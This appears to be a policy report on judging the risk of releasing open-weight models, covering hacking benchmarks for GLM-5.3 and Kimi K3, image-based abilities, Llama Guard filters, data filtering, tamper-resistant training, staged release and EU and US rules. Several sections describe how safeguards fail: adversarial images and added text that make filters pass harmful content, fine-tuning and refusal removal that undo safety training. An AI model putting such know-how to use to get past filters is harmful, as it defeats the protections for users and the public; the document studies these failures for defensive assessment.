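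On a second test, with 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 4 percent, Mythos Preview 6 percent and GLM-5.2 zero. Anthropic thinks GLM-5.3 crossed a threshold by scoring above zero. Four tasks are weak evidence for that, but the browser test and a trial by one of Anthropic's researchers support it. In the trial, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a working attack, with less than an hour of the researcher's attention over a day.

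Suppose a developer has a new open model that also scores 4 percent on the second test. In June, the model would add a dangerous ability that GLM-5.2 did not show at all, but by October it would add nothing compared with GLM-5.3. The marginal-risk argument therefore leads to opposite conclusions about the same files, even though the harm they could do has not changed.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far the open models that set the baseline lag behind the best closed models. At hacking, GLM-5.2 was 4 to 7 months behind, while open models from the first nine months of 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind. If that continues, a developer that waits about half a year will usually find that its model adds little harm, so the argument would delay releases more than it prevents them.

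Delaying a release can still help if people use the time to strengthen their defenses. Thinking Machines argues that a model held back today can become less risky as defenses improve, and it favors widening access in stages. Z.ai initially held back GLM-5.3's weights for safety testing. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments.

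GLM-5.3 also shows how much further training can add. Axios reports that Z.ai had the model practice hacking tasks. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company improved the model's coding and agent skills solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. Anyone could already download GLM-5.2, and a test that only removed its refusals would have missed much of what a skilled team could get from it by training it further. Few attackers have the resources of an AI company, and OpenAI's specialized training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, but the GLM-5.3 result is a reason to repeat that training on newer models.

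Better test results do not prove that attacks have increased. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) relays the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. Lambert took this as a point against banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but investigators may not learn which model an attacker used, and a month is a short time. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, although CAISI's separate assessment makes Anthropic's main finding more credible.

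In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in finding software flaws. That judgment now needs revisiting. They stated their assumptions, including that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defense would not change dramatically. A developer that publishes a marginal-risk assessment should also state its assumptions, and give the date and the exact versions of the models it used for comparison.

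### Dangerous abilities that depend on images

Tests of a vision-language model also need to cover harm that a text-only model could not cause. They should separately measure how well the model can recognize people, work out a photograph's location, and find faults in laboratory work from pictures. Thinking Machines publishes no scores for these abilities, and OpenAI's study could not cover them because gpt-oss does not accept images.

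The closest published figures measure general image understanding. MMMU Pro is a harder version of the college-level test on which Pixtral scored 52.0 percent, and CharXiv tests reasoning about charts from scientific papers. The scores below are percentages from the two Inkling model cards.

| Model | Weights | MMMU Pro | CharXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Open | 73.5 | 78.1 |
| Inkling-Small | Open | 74.0 | 77.4 |
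| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 75.0 | 77.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | Open | 75.4 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Open | 77.3 | 80.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 79.0 | 80.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 83.0 | 84.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 84.2 | 86.5 |

Both Inkling models scored below Kimi K2.6 on both tests, which supports the claim that they did not advance the abilities of open models. The questions are harmless, so refusals should hardly affect the scores. But a model can be good at charts and poor at recognizing places, depending on the photographs in its training data, so the table cannot replace tests of the three dangerous abilities.

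The baseline should change again in November. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) presents a stronger model that reads images. The company launched the model on 5 November as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing.

Refusals can hide a model's ability to recognize people, so GPT-4V's zero accuracy at naming them does not show what it could do if it did not refuse. A test of a helpful-only variant should use photographs without names or captions.

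The comparison should include face-search websites, which already match photographs of strangers with pictures on the web. These sites are probably better at matching faces than a general vision-language model, so the model may add more risk by combining clues, such as a school badge, a uniform and a street sign. Fine-tuning should be tested separately, because someone could train the model to recognize a chosen group of people. Kapoor and colleagues found that much of the danger from open image generators came from fine-tuning on particular people.

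**Locating photographs.** A stalker might use the model to find a person from a picture taken at home. Testers can give the model recent photographs that are not on the web, with the location data removed, and measure how far each guess is from the true location. The share of guesses within one kilometer is more relevant to this threat than the share in the correct country. The baselines would be other open models and a person with a search engine and the same amount of time. Speed also matters because someone could run a downloaded model on thousands of photographs without a provider noticing the pattern.

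SecureBio's Virology Troubleshooting test is already suitable for measuring how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work. It contains questions about what went wrong in an experiment, and the original version includes images from laboratories. Human experts score 22 percent on average. For the gpt-oss study, OpenAI and SecureBio used only the 101 questions that did not need an image. A developer that copied this method for a vision-language model would leave out the questions that matter most for image input.

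The number of questions also limits how small a difference such a test can detect. With 101 questions and a score near 40 percent, the margin of error is almost 10 points in either direction, so an increase of 3 to 5 points on this test alone could easily be due to chance. Averaging several tests or comparing the models question by question gives a more precise estimate.

Testers could measure what the image itself contributes by giving a helpful-only variant each problem in three forms: with the picture, with an expert's written description instead, and with a beginner's description instead. Suppose the model solves 45 percent of the problems with the pictures, 43 percent with the experts' descriptions and 25 percent with the beginners'. Image input would then add 2 percentage points for an expert, who knows which details to mention, and 20 for a beginner. Meta's statement that image understanding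 probably did not raise Llama 3.2 Vision's scientific capability could therefore be true for experts but wrong for beginners, the group that OpenAI's "High" level in biology is about.

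## Judging the safeguards offered alongside the weights

If tests of a helpful-only variant suggest that a model could add to harm, the developer can withhold the model or look for a safeguard that reduces the risk. Anyone who downloads the model can leave out a filter, but safeguards that change the weights come with every copy.

| Safeguard | Whom it protects against | Does it work when the person running the model is misusing it? |
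|---|---|---|
| Filter on prompts and answers | Customers who misuse a company's product | No, they can leave it out |
| Removing dangerous material from training data | People who want that knowledge from the model | Partly, unless they supply the knowledge themselves |
| Tamper-resistant training | People who weaken refusals by accident or with little effort | Hardly, on current evidence |
| Staged release through a hosted service | Users of the service | Only until the developer publishes the weights |

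### How Llama Guard 3 Vision works

Meta made its filter Llama Guard 3 Vision by fine-tuning the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision to label conversations "safe" or "unsafe" and list any of 13 hazard categories that apply, such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm. It can check a user's image and text before the main model replies, or check the model's written answer together with the prompt. If a user shows a photograph of a real person and asks what made her famous, the filter should flag any answer that tries to identify her, even incorrectly.

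The paper *Llama Guard 3 Vision* describes how Meta built the training data for its safety filter of the same name. People wrote prompts to go with images, and Llama models wrote the answers. Meta used jailbreaks to get harmful answers. Human labelers or the largest Llama 3.1 model then marked each example as safe or unsafe. The final set had 22,500 examples for checking prompts and 40,034 for checking answers, including older text-only examples with a dummy image added. Because Llama models wrote the answers to the image prompts, a company that wants to use the filter with Pixtral or Qwen should first test it on that model's answers.

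### Meta's results beside GPT-4o

Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Meta measured all three on its own test set.

| Task | Classifier | Precision (percent) | Recall (percent) | False-positive rate (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking prompts | Llama Guard 3 Vision | 89.1 | 62.3 | 5.2 |
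| Checking prompts | GPT-4o | 54.4 | 84.3 | 48.5 |
| Checking answers | Llama Guard 3 Vision | 96.1 | 91.6 | 1.6 |
| Checking answers | GPT-4o | 57.9 | 78.8 | 24.3 |

Llama Guard did better at checking answers than prompts. Meta says this is because prompts are often ambiguous. If someone asks how to buy "this" and the photograph shows several objects, it's unclear which one they mean.

The comparison favors Llama Guard because Meta had trained it on the same hazard categories, while GPT-4o received only a description of them. GPT-4o also sometimes refused to classify an item. Meta counted each refusal as "unsafe", so refusals on harmless items would have raised GPT-4o's false-positive rate.

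Precision also depends on how common harmful answers are. The published rates imply that about 30 percent of the answers in Meta's test were harmful. If only 1 percent of a service's answers were harmful, 10,000 answers would include 100 harmful ones. At the same recall and false-positive rate, the filter would catch about 92 of them and wrongly flag about 158 harmless answers, so only 37 percent of its flags would be correct.

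The F1 scores Meta reports for answers also varied by category, from 99.5 percent for weapons of mass destruction to 69.8 percent for child sexual exploitation. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R).

Meta optimized the filter for English prompts with one image, and does not intend it for images alone or text alone. Meta also warns that some categories, including defamation and elections, may require up-to-date facts that the filter lacks.

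### Attacks on the filter

Meta tested the filter against attackers with white-box access to it, using 100 harmful conversations with images and 100 without. The table shows how often the filter labeled harmful content as safe.

| What the attacker changed | What the filter checked | Before (percent) | After (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, by up to 8/255 | Prompt | 21 | 70 |
| Image, without limit | Prompt | 21 | 82 |
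| Image, by up to 8/255 | Answer | 6 | 22 |
| Image, without limit | Answer | 6 | 27 |
| Text added to the prompt | Prompt | 4 | 72 |
| Text added to the prompt | Answer | 16 | 30 |
| Text added to the answer | Answer | 16 | 75 |

Checking answers is more robust than checking prompts because the filter relies mainly on the answer, which the attacker doesn't write. To get the 75 percent result, the attacker must make the main model include a specially calculated string in its answer, which would be difficult on a hosted service. Meta capped the length of each search, however, so an attacker who searched longer might do better. Meta recommends checking both prompts and answers.

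These attacks matter mainly to companies that offer the model to the public with the filter running.

### Llama Guard 4 and the outside tests

Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* describes the successor, a 12-billion-parameter filter cut down from the Llama 4 Scout model. It can check several images at once and text in several languages. Meta added training examples with two to five images and introduced a text-only category for abuse of tools that run code.

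Llama Guard 4 had a recall of 41 percent and a false-positive rate of 9 percent on answers to prompts with one image. Meta says this recall is 10 points higher than Llama Guard 3 Vision's, which implies 31 percent for the older filter, but the paper on the older filter gives 91.6 percent. Both figures for the older filter come from Meta's in-house tests.

Averaging the category scores in the first paper gives the filter an F1 of about 88 percent, while the later card implies 30 percent. The later test gives every hazard category equal weight, but so does this average, so the weighting does not explain the gap. The later test set was probably much harder, or its labels followed different rules. Meta does not explain the difference.

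On inputs with several images, Llama Guard 4's recall was 61 percent, 20 points above its predecessor's. However, the predecessor received only the last image, so it could not have detected harm that depended on the others.

Llama Guard 4 has the same image encoder as Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. An image designed to mislead that encoder might therefore get past both the model and its filter, so companies that use them together should test for this.

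Other teams have found low scores for both filters. *SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group's AI Security Lab, compares filters and general models on eight public test sets of images and text, including VLSBench, whose written prompts do not reveal the harm in the image. The table shows F1 in percent.

| Classifier | Average of eight test sets | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 41 | 7 |
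| Llama Guard 4 | 50 | 12 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 65 | 76 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83 | 88 |
| SingGuard 8B | 91 | 97 |

Qwen3-VL 8B is a general vision-language model, yet it did better than both of Meta's filters. Ant Group's own filter came first, but the company had trained it on other parts of some of the same datasets. The test sets also define harm in their own ways, which puts a filter trained on Meta's categories at a disadvantage. Meta cites this kind of mismatch as its reason for not publishing comparisons with competitors.

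*GuardReasoner-VL* (2025), which also presents a rival filter, reports an F1 of 41.4 percent for Llama Guard 3 Vision on answers from the SPA-VL dataset. Ant Group reports 42.7 percent on the same dataset. In Röttger and colleagues' human-labeled MSTS results, Llama Guard 3 Vision caught only 20 percent of unsafe answers. These results and Meta's later figure make the original 91.6 percent a poor estimate of what the filter would catch elsewhere.

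### Testing a system and testing the weights

Suppose a model answers 300 of 1,000 harmful prompts, and a filter catches 80 percent of those answers. The attack success rate is then 6 percent on a hosted service and 30 percent on a downloaded copy without the filter. In general, if a model answers a share a of harmful prompts and the filter catches a share c of those answers, the rate for the whole system is

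s = a(1 − c).

Meta ran its large-scale adversarial tests of Llama models on this kind of combined system. Without a or c, a reader cannot work out how the model behaves alone. Suppose a second model answers 10 percent of harmful prompts and its filter catches 40 percent of those answers, so its system rate is also 6 percent. Without a filter, the first model gives harmful answers three times as often as the second, even though the two systems look equally safe.

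The system rate is only as reliable as the estimate of c, the share of harmful answers the filter catches. For a model that answers 30 percent of harmful prompts, the system rate is 2.5 percent using Meta's first recall figure for Llama Guard 3 Vision, and 20.7 percent using the figure implied by a later model card. The filter may also be worse at catching the answers that get past a model's refusals, so testers have to measure c on those answers.

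A developer that publishes a model and a filter together should report the rate for the model alone, the rate for the pair, and the share of harmless conversations that the filter blocks. A company can use all three figures to decide whether the filter is worth installing.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start instead of relying on refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training text models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their strict filter removed every document that contained at least two listed keywords, which was 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a classifier in a later training phase to keep some of the flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the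 computation used for training.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over ten times as much as the best defenses added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary text did not restore that knowledge either.

The attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, so computation is not much of an obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to get. The research dataset they used, together with related datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, and material on real weapons would probably be harder to assemble.

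The main objection to filtering is that someone can give the model the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions about biological threats. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, reduced their ability to use the passage, but no defense held when the attacker also fine-tuned the model. If the information is easy to find, though, people could read it themselves, so the model's contribution may be small.

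This weakness could matter more for a model that reads images, because a user could photograph a textbook page or a laboratory diagram. Nobody has shown how well filtering works for such a model, since O'Brien and colleagues tested only text. Casper and colleagues list filtering across different kinds of data as an open problem. A developer would have to check pictures, captions and any text inside the pictures, and a keyword list would miss an unlabeled diagram. Training a filtered text model on unfiltered images could also restore some of the removed knowledge.

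Filtering also seems to work better for specialized knowledge than for general behavior, such as toxic language or willingness to comply with harmful requests. Even for knowledge, the results depend on the method, and Casper and colleagues point out that one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. A strict filter can also discard too much. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, and proposes filtering individual tokens rather than whole documents.

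### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering by also training the model to be bad at the unwanted subject. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After every 50 ordinary training steps on filtered data, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical text they had removed. If ordinary training changes the weights θ by −η∇L, where L is the prediction error and η the step size, the suppression step reverses the sign:

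θ ← θ + cη∇L(medical text),

where c sets the strength of the suppression.

Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data did. The table shows how much text this took for models with about 1 billion parameters.

| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
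| Document filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 20 times |

The relative gain is large and grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 percent of the text used for pretraining, so anyone with suitable data would still need little compute to undo the suppression. The experiment also covered only small text models.

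Document filtering looks far weaker here than in O'Brien and colleagues' tests, where filtered models resisted 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, but the studies used different models and measured recovery differently. A model may learn to predict medical prose long before it can answer specialist questions, so a developer should measure recovery on the dangerous tasks themselves.

### Training a model to resist tampering

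Developers can also try to protect a model after pretraining by training it against simulated tampering. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced an early method, TAR, and tested it with 26 fine-tuning attacks on biology and 24 each on chemistry and cybersecurity. TAR withstood many of these attacks, which usually ran for 500 fine-tuning steps. It was less reliable against low-compute methods like LoRA, a serious gap because so many people use them.

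Later tests were less favorable. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight text models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with added defenses. They tuned each attack to the model and counted only altered versions that kept at least 90 percent of the original model's score on a general knowledge test. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with 1 the most harmful. On every model, at least one attack raised this harmfulness score above 0.74.

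TAR lowered the worst score for Llama 3 8B from 0.88 to 0.76. However, the TAR model scored about 18 percent on the knowledge test, compared with 45 percent for the undefended model. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but the model also got more questions wrong. Few developers would accept such a large drop in performance for such a small gain in safety.

Some defenses helped against weak attacks. When Hossain and colleagues limited the fine-tuning to 64 steps and made only 2 percent of the data harmful, a tuned defense called Booster cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Booster could protect a company whose training data contains a few bad examples, but it was largely ineffective against full-strength attacks.

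Casper and colleagues estimate that the best defenses withstand only several hundred fine-tuning steps when outsiders attack them, although developers often report thousands. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Neither TAR's original tests nor TamperBench covers models that read images. Attackers could also fine-tune such a model on images or replace its image encoder, and a defense trained against text attacks might not withstand either.

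### Releasing the model in stages

A developer can also delay publishing the weights while people use the model through a hosted service. Thinking Machines proposes starting with a small group of users, then opening a monitored service to the public, and eventually publishing the weights if the evidence supports it. A hosted fine-tuning service, where customers train the model but the provider keeps the weights, can add a stage between the public service and the release of the weights.

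In a staged release, security teams can use early access to fix their systems, and selected researchers can study the model's internals. Public use can then reveal kinds of misuse that the developer did not anticipate.

The evidence for staged release is mostly precedent. Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could prepare defenses, and the winning team in a US government cybersecurity contest fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. These cases show how defenders can use early access, but not how much misuse a staged release prevents. Thinking Machines also has a commercial interest, since it runs a hosted fine-tuning service called Tinker.

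GPT-4V is still the best example of a hosted trial for a model that reads images. Its early users helped OpenAI find errors and refine its safeguards over several months. OpenAI never published the weights, so the case does not show whether a hosted trial makes a later open release safer. Thinking Machines planned only about a week between the hosted launch of Inkling 2 Small and the publication of its weights. That is enough time to catch obvious faults, but probably too little to learn how people misuse a model.

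The main objection is that attackers who expect monitoring may behave well on the hosted service and misuse the model once they can download it. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer using a fine-tuning service as a step toward open release would normally not restrict the training data, so that it could observe more realistic misuse. But that would also let customers create harmful versions during the trial. Thinking Machines, by contrast, counts the provider's ability to maintain guardrails as a benefit of hosting.

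Casper and colleagues also discuss keeping some of a model's layers on the developer's server while users run the rest. The developer would keep some control, but this slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small.

Thinking Machines has not yet decided what evidence should move a model to the next stage or stop its release. A developer should decide this before the trial begins, for example by naming the kinds of misuse that would delay publication and the minimum time needed to look for them. Otherwise, a hosted launch may only briefly delay a release the developer has already decided to make.

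## Re-assessing after release, and who is responsible

Once the weights are public, nobody can correct every copy, but the developer and other parties can still change a good deal around them.

### What can still change

The easiest correction is to update the model card. A new warning there reaches people who are choosing a model, but a company that installed the model a year ago has little reason to read the page again. Meta asks for contact details before a download, so it could send some of those companies a notice listing the affected versions, the problem and the recommended fix, as software companies do for security flaws. People who got the weights from someone else's copy would not receive it.

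The developer can also publish a safer version. On the download page for *Llama-3.2-11B-Vision*, Meta describes the model as "static" and writes that future versions may improve its safety. But companies that have tuned the old version for their own products may have good reasons not to switch.

Companies that host a copy can add filters to their own service at any time. A hub such as Hugging Face can take down variants that have had their refusals removed. But 10a Labs found 73 repackaged copies of a single altered Mistral model, so removing one page may achieve little. Casper and colleagues note that withdrawing a model from service can still make it much less accessible. Removal probably works best against casual users.

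The cards show little sign of correction so far. In late August 2026, Meta's page still listed none of the attack success rates that outsiders had measured since the release. It is unclear whether Mistral AI edited its Pixtral card after Enkrypt AI's adverse findings, or whether Alibaba edited its Qwen-VL cards after outside tests. Hugging Face keeps earlier versions of its pages, so anyone can compare them. A dated change log, like the one in OpenAI's Astra card, would make that comparison unnecessary.

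### Events that should trigger a new assessment

An assessment covers the attacks, tools and uses that the testers knew about at the time. The developer should list in advance the events that would make it test again.

| Event | Who is likely to notice first | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a new attack on the model or its image encoder | Outside researchers | Attack success rates with access to the whole model and to the encoder alone |
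| A variant without refusals becomes popular | The hub that hosts it | The variant's dangerous abilities, with and without images |
| A stronger model appears with the same encoder | The stronger model's developer | Whether images that defeat one model also defeat the other |
| A company gives the model a new use, such as control of a computer | That company | Refusal of harmful tasks, and resistance to instructions that appear on the screen |
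| A new tool makes safety removal easier | Security researchers | The cost of removing the refusals |
| Someone finds a mistake in the original tests | Anyone who repeats them | The affected tests |

Each party has only some of the information about how a released model is used. A hub can count downloads but does not know what people do with the files. A deployer, a company that builds the model into a product, knows only about its own use. The developer may know neither the download counts nor the uses unless people report problems. Meta lists four places to report them: a public issue tracker, a form for risky outputs, a page for security bugs and an email address for breaches of its use policy.

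The developer should set a numerical threshold for popularity in advance, such as 10,000 downloads in a month, so that it cannot later decide that a variant isn't popular enough to matter. Download counts are a crude measure, since automated systems can inflate them and one copy can serve thousands of people.

Giving a model control of a computer warrants a new test, even if the weights have not changed. Suppose a shop uses a model to describe product photographs, then connects it to a browser so it can order stock. An altered image that used to cause a wrong description could now cause a wrong payment. The developer's original refusal tests would not cover this risk, because they only examined written answers.

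After a bad result, deployers can add a filter or change models, a hub can use the result to decide which variants to remove, and the developer can avoid repeating the mistake in its next release.

### What Llama 3.2's terms forbid

Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 includes an acceptable use policy that prohibits, among other things, using the model for violence, child exploitation, malicious code, weapons, military purposes, fraud or the unlicensed practice of a profession. Deployers must also tell their users about any known dangers of their AI system.

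The clause most relevant to safety removal forbids any action "to intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". It also covers anyone who facilitates this, which could include the author of a removal tool. A hospital that accidentally weakens the model's refusals while training it on hospital forms has probably not broken the rule, because the clause specifies intentional acts.

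The policy has no exception for research. On a plain reading, a university team that removes the refusals to find out how much the removal costs would breach it, even though an outside assessor needs to run that test. Meta could fix this by exempting researchers who keep the altered weights private.

Other terms make altered versions easier to trace. Anyone who distributes a model built with Llama 3.2 must include the licence and put "Llama" at the start of the model's name. Honest developers will comply, and a hub can remove a model that lacks the licence or the required name.

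Under the licence, Meta also provides the model without a warranty and makes users solely responsible for deciding whether it is appropriate to use or redistribute. These terms apply between Meta and its licensees as far as the law allows, but they do not bind third parties harmed by someone's use of the model.

### The European exclusion

Meta does not license the multimodal Llama 3.2 models to individuals who live in the European Union or companies based there. The exclusion does not apply to the text-only models, or to people in the EU who use a finished product that contains a multimodal model.

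Meta announced the decision in July 2024, before the release. The Hindu quotes its reason, "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", and links the dispute to EU concerns under data protection law about companies training AI on customers' data. A spokesperson confirmed the decision, according to the Irish Examiner's *Meta blames 'unpredictable' regulators*. GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws* describes a later open letter about open-source and multimodal models, in which Meta, Ericsson, Spotify and other companies complained of "inconsistent regulatory decision making".

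Meta's stated reason for the exclusion is regulatory, so the exclusion is not evidence that the company considered the vision models more dangerous. It also does little for safety, because someone in Berlin who wants to misuse the model can get a copy elsewhere. It does prevent safety researchers there from running the model if they respect the licence.

### The EU's exemptions for open models

The EU AI Act places most duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", roughly the organization that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that uploads its weights to a public hub for download in the EU has put the model on the market, which makes the developer, rather than the hub, the provider.

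Providers of open models do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and those based outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training content. The documentation they do not have to prepare includes the model's testing process and "the results of its evaluation", so the exemption removes the duty to record information that a safety assessor would want.

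The exemption depends on the licence. Pixtral's Apache 2.0 licence probably qualifies, since it lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. Llama 3.2's licence almost certainly doesn't qualify, because companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users at release need separate permission from Meta, and the European Commission gives limits based on the number of users as an example of a disqualifying term. The Commission also treats collecting personal data as a form of payment unless the data serves only the model's security, so Meta's request for contact details may be another obstacle. The Commission accepts proportionate safety terms that restrict dangerous uses. It is less clear whether these can include a ban on removing safety measures, because such a ban restricts modification.

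All these exemptions end if the model poses "systemic risk". The law presumes this when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can also designate a model below that level. The provider must then keep assessing and reducing the risks, and report serious incidents. The provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, but the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason. That is sensible for open weights, since downloaders can remove the safeguards.

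The larger Llama 3.2 Vision model may be close to the line. Its image training and tuning took about 1.78 million processor hours. Assuming 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, that is

1.78 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations,

or about a quarter of the threshold. Training the underlying text model probably took more than that again.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model.

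This indicator misses safety removal almost completely. For the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision, the threshold of a third of the computation used for image training and tuning is about 82,000 processor hours, and it would be higher if the text model were counted. Meta's own tuning, including the safety training, took 1,120 hours, or 1.4 percent of the threshold. Someone who used as much computation to undo that tuning would therefore remain far below it.

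The Commission could still decide that removing the refusals significantly changes a model's systemic risk, because the one-third test is only indicative. But in its guidelines, the Commission justifies the test by the amount of computation and data involved, and acknowledges that few modifications currently meet it. A fine-tuner whose modification meets the test has to document only that modification, unless the original model posed systemic risk. If it did, the fine-tuner takes on the systemic-risk duties for the new version and must notify the Commission.

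### How the duties divide

Deployers have their own duties under the AI Act as providers of the finished system. They can also take on the model provider's duties. If a developer has clearly excluded the EU market for its model, including use in products intended for that market, a company that brings the model into the EU inside a product becomes the model's provider.

Meta's exclusion probably doesn't go that far. Its terms would allow an American company to sell a product in France that contains the model, and Meta might remain the provider.

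| Party | What it controls after release | Duty under Llama 3.2's terms | Position under the EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Model card, new versions, its own hosted service | Few; Meta disclaims warranties | Provider of the model |
| Hub | Listings and removals | No separate role | Not the provider of a model that others upload |
| Fine-tuner | Training data and the variant's own card | Keep the licence and name; leave safety measures in place | Provider only after a significant change |
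| Deployer | Filters, monitoring and choice of version | Follow the use policy and disclose known dangers | Provider of the system, and sometimes of the model |

Legal duties leave gaps that the parties should fill voluntarily. Only the fine-tuner knows exactly how a variant differs from the original, so it should repeat the refusal tests and publish the results. The deployer should test the exact version it uses, with its filters on and off. A hub could require uploaders to name the original model and state whether its refusals remain. A record of each change would also help, because Casper and colleagues warn that many parties in several countries often modify an open model in turn, which makes it harder to establish who is accountable for harm.

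The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists evaluations, limits on market access and fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a recall, but recalling an open-weight model would remove the official download and leave other copies in use. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

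Providers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. Meta declined to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, so it has to show compliance another way. Providers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Qwen-VL, Qwen2-VL, Pixtral and Llama 3.2 Vision all came out before the cutoff.

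### State laws and the federal testing framework

In the United States, the main binding rules come from the states. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarizes two of them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The revenue threshold exempts small companies and volunteers, who publish many of the model variants with refusals removed.

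The federal government has a voluntary testing framework that followed a June 2026 executive order. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Agencies then measure the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark.

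The White House's framework for evaluating AI models reportedly excludes open-weight models. On 4 August, the administration told leading companies that it would not safety-test these models, according to two sources in Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026). Guancha's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the exclusion applies to Chinese models too, which would include Alibaba's Qwen series. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) cites people familiar with the framework who expect that open models could face review later if their capabilities advance sharply. Outsiders cannot check these reports against the framework itself, because the White House has no plans to publish it, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

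Early access is more useful for an open release than a closed one, because the developer cannot correct every copy of the weights after release. Starting with closed models is still reasonable, since the strongest open models usually trail them by some months and the government will often have seen similar abilities already. Campus Technology notes that excluding open models becomes harder to defend as they approach the hacking ability of closed ones. Even if the framework included open models, it would reveal little about risks from images, because it is about hacking.

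Federal policy does not require developers to build in safeguards, according to Sun Media's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), an article about a company that sells access to a model with most of its refusals removed.

### A government test of Kimi K3

US officials do test open models outside the framework. In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI and the UK's AISI tested Kimi K3, which can read images (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*). The agencies published their results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot AI's deadline for releasing the weights.

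| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score for building attacks on known browser flaws | 32 percent | 24 percent | Significantly higher |
| Flaws for which the model gained full control of code execution | 0 of 41 | Not stated | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step simulated network attack | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |

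Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once someone gives it access and directs it to do so. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent, so the test shows that the model can complete the attack, but not how reliably. The simulated network also had no active defenders.

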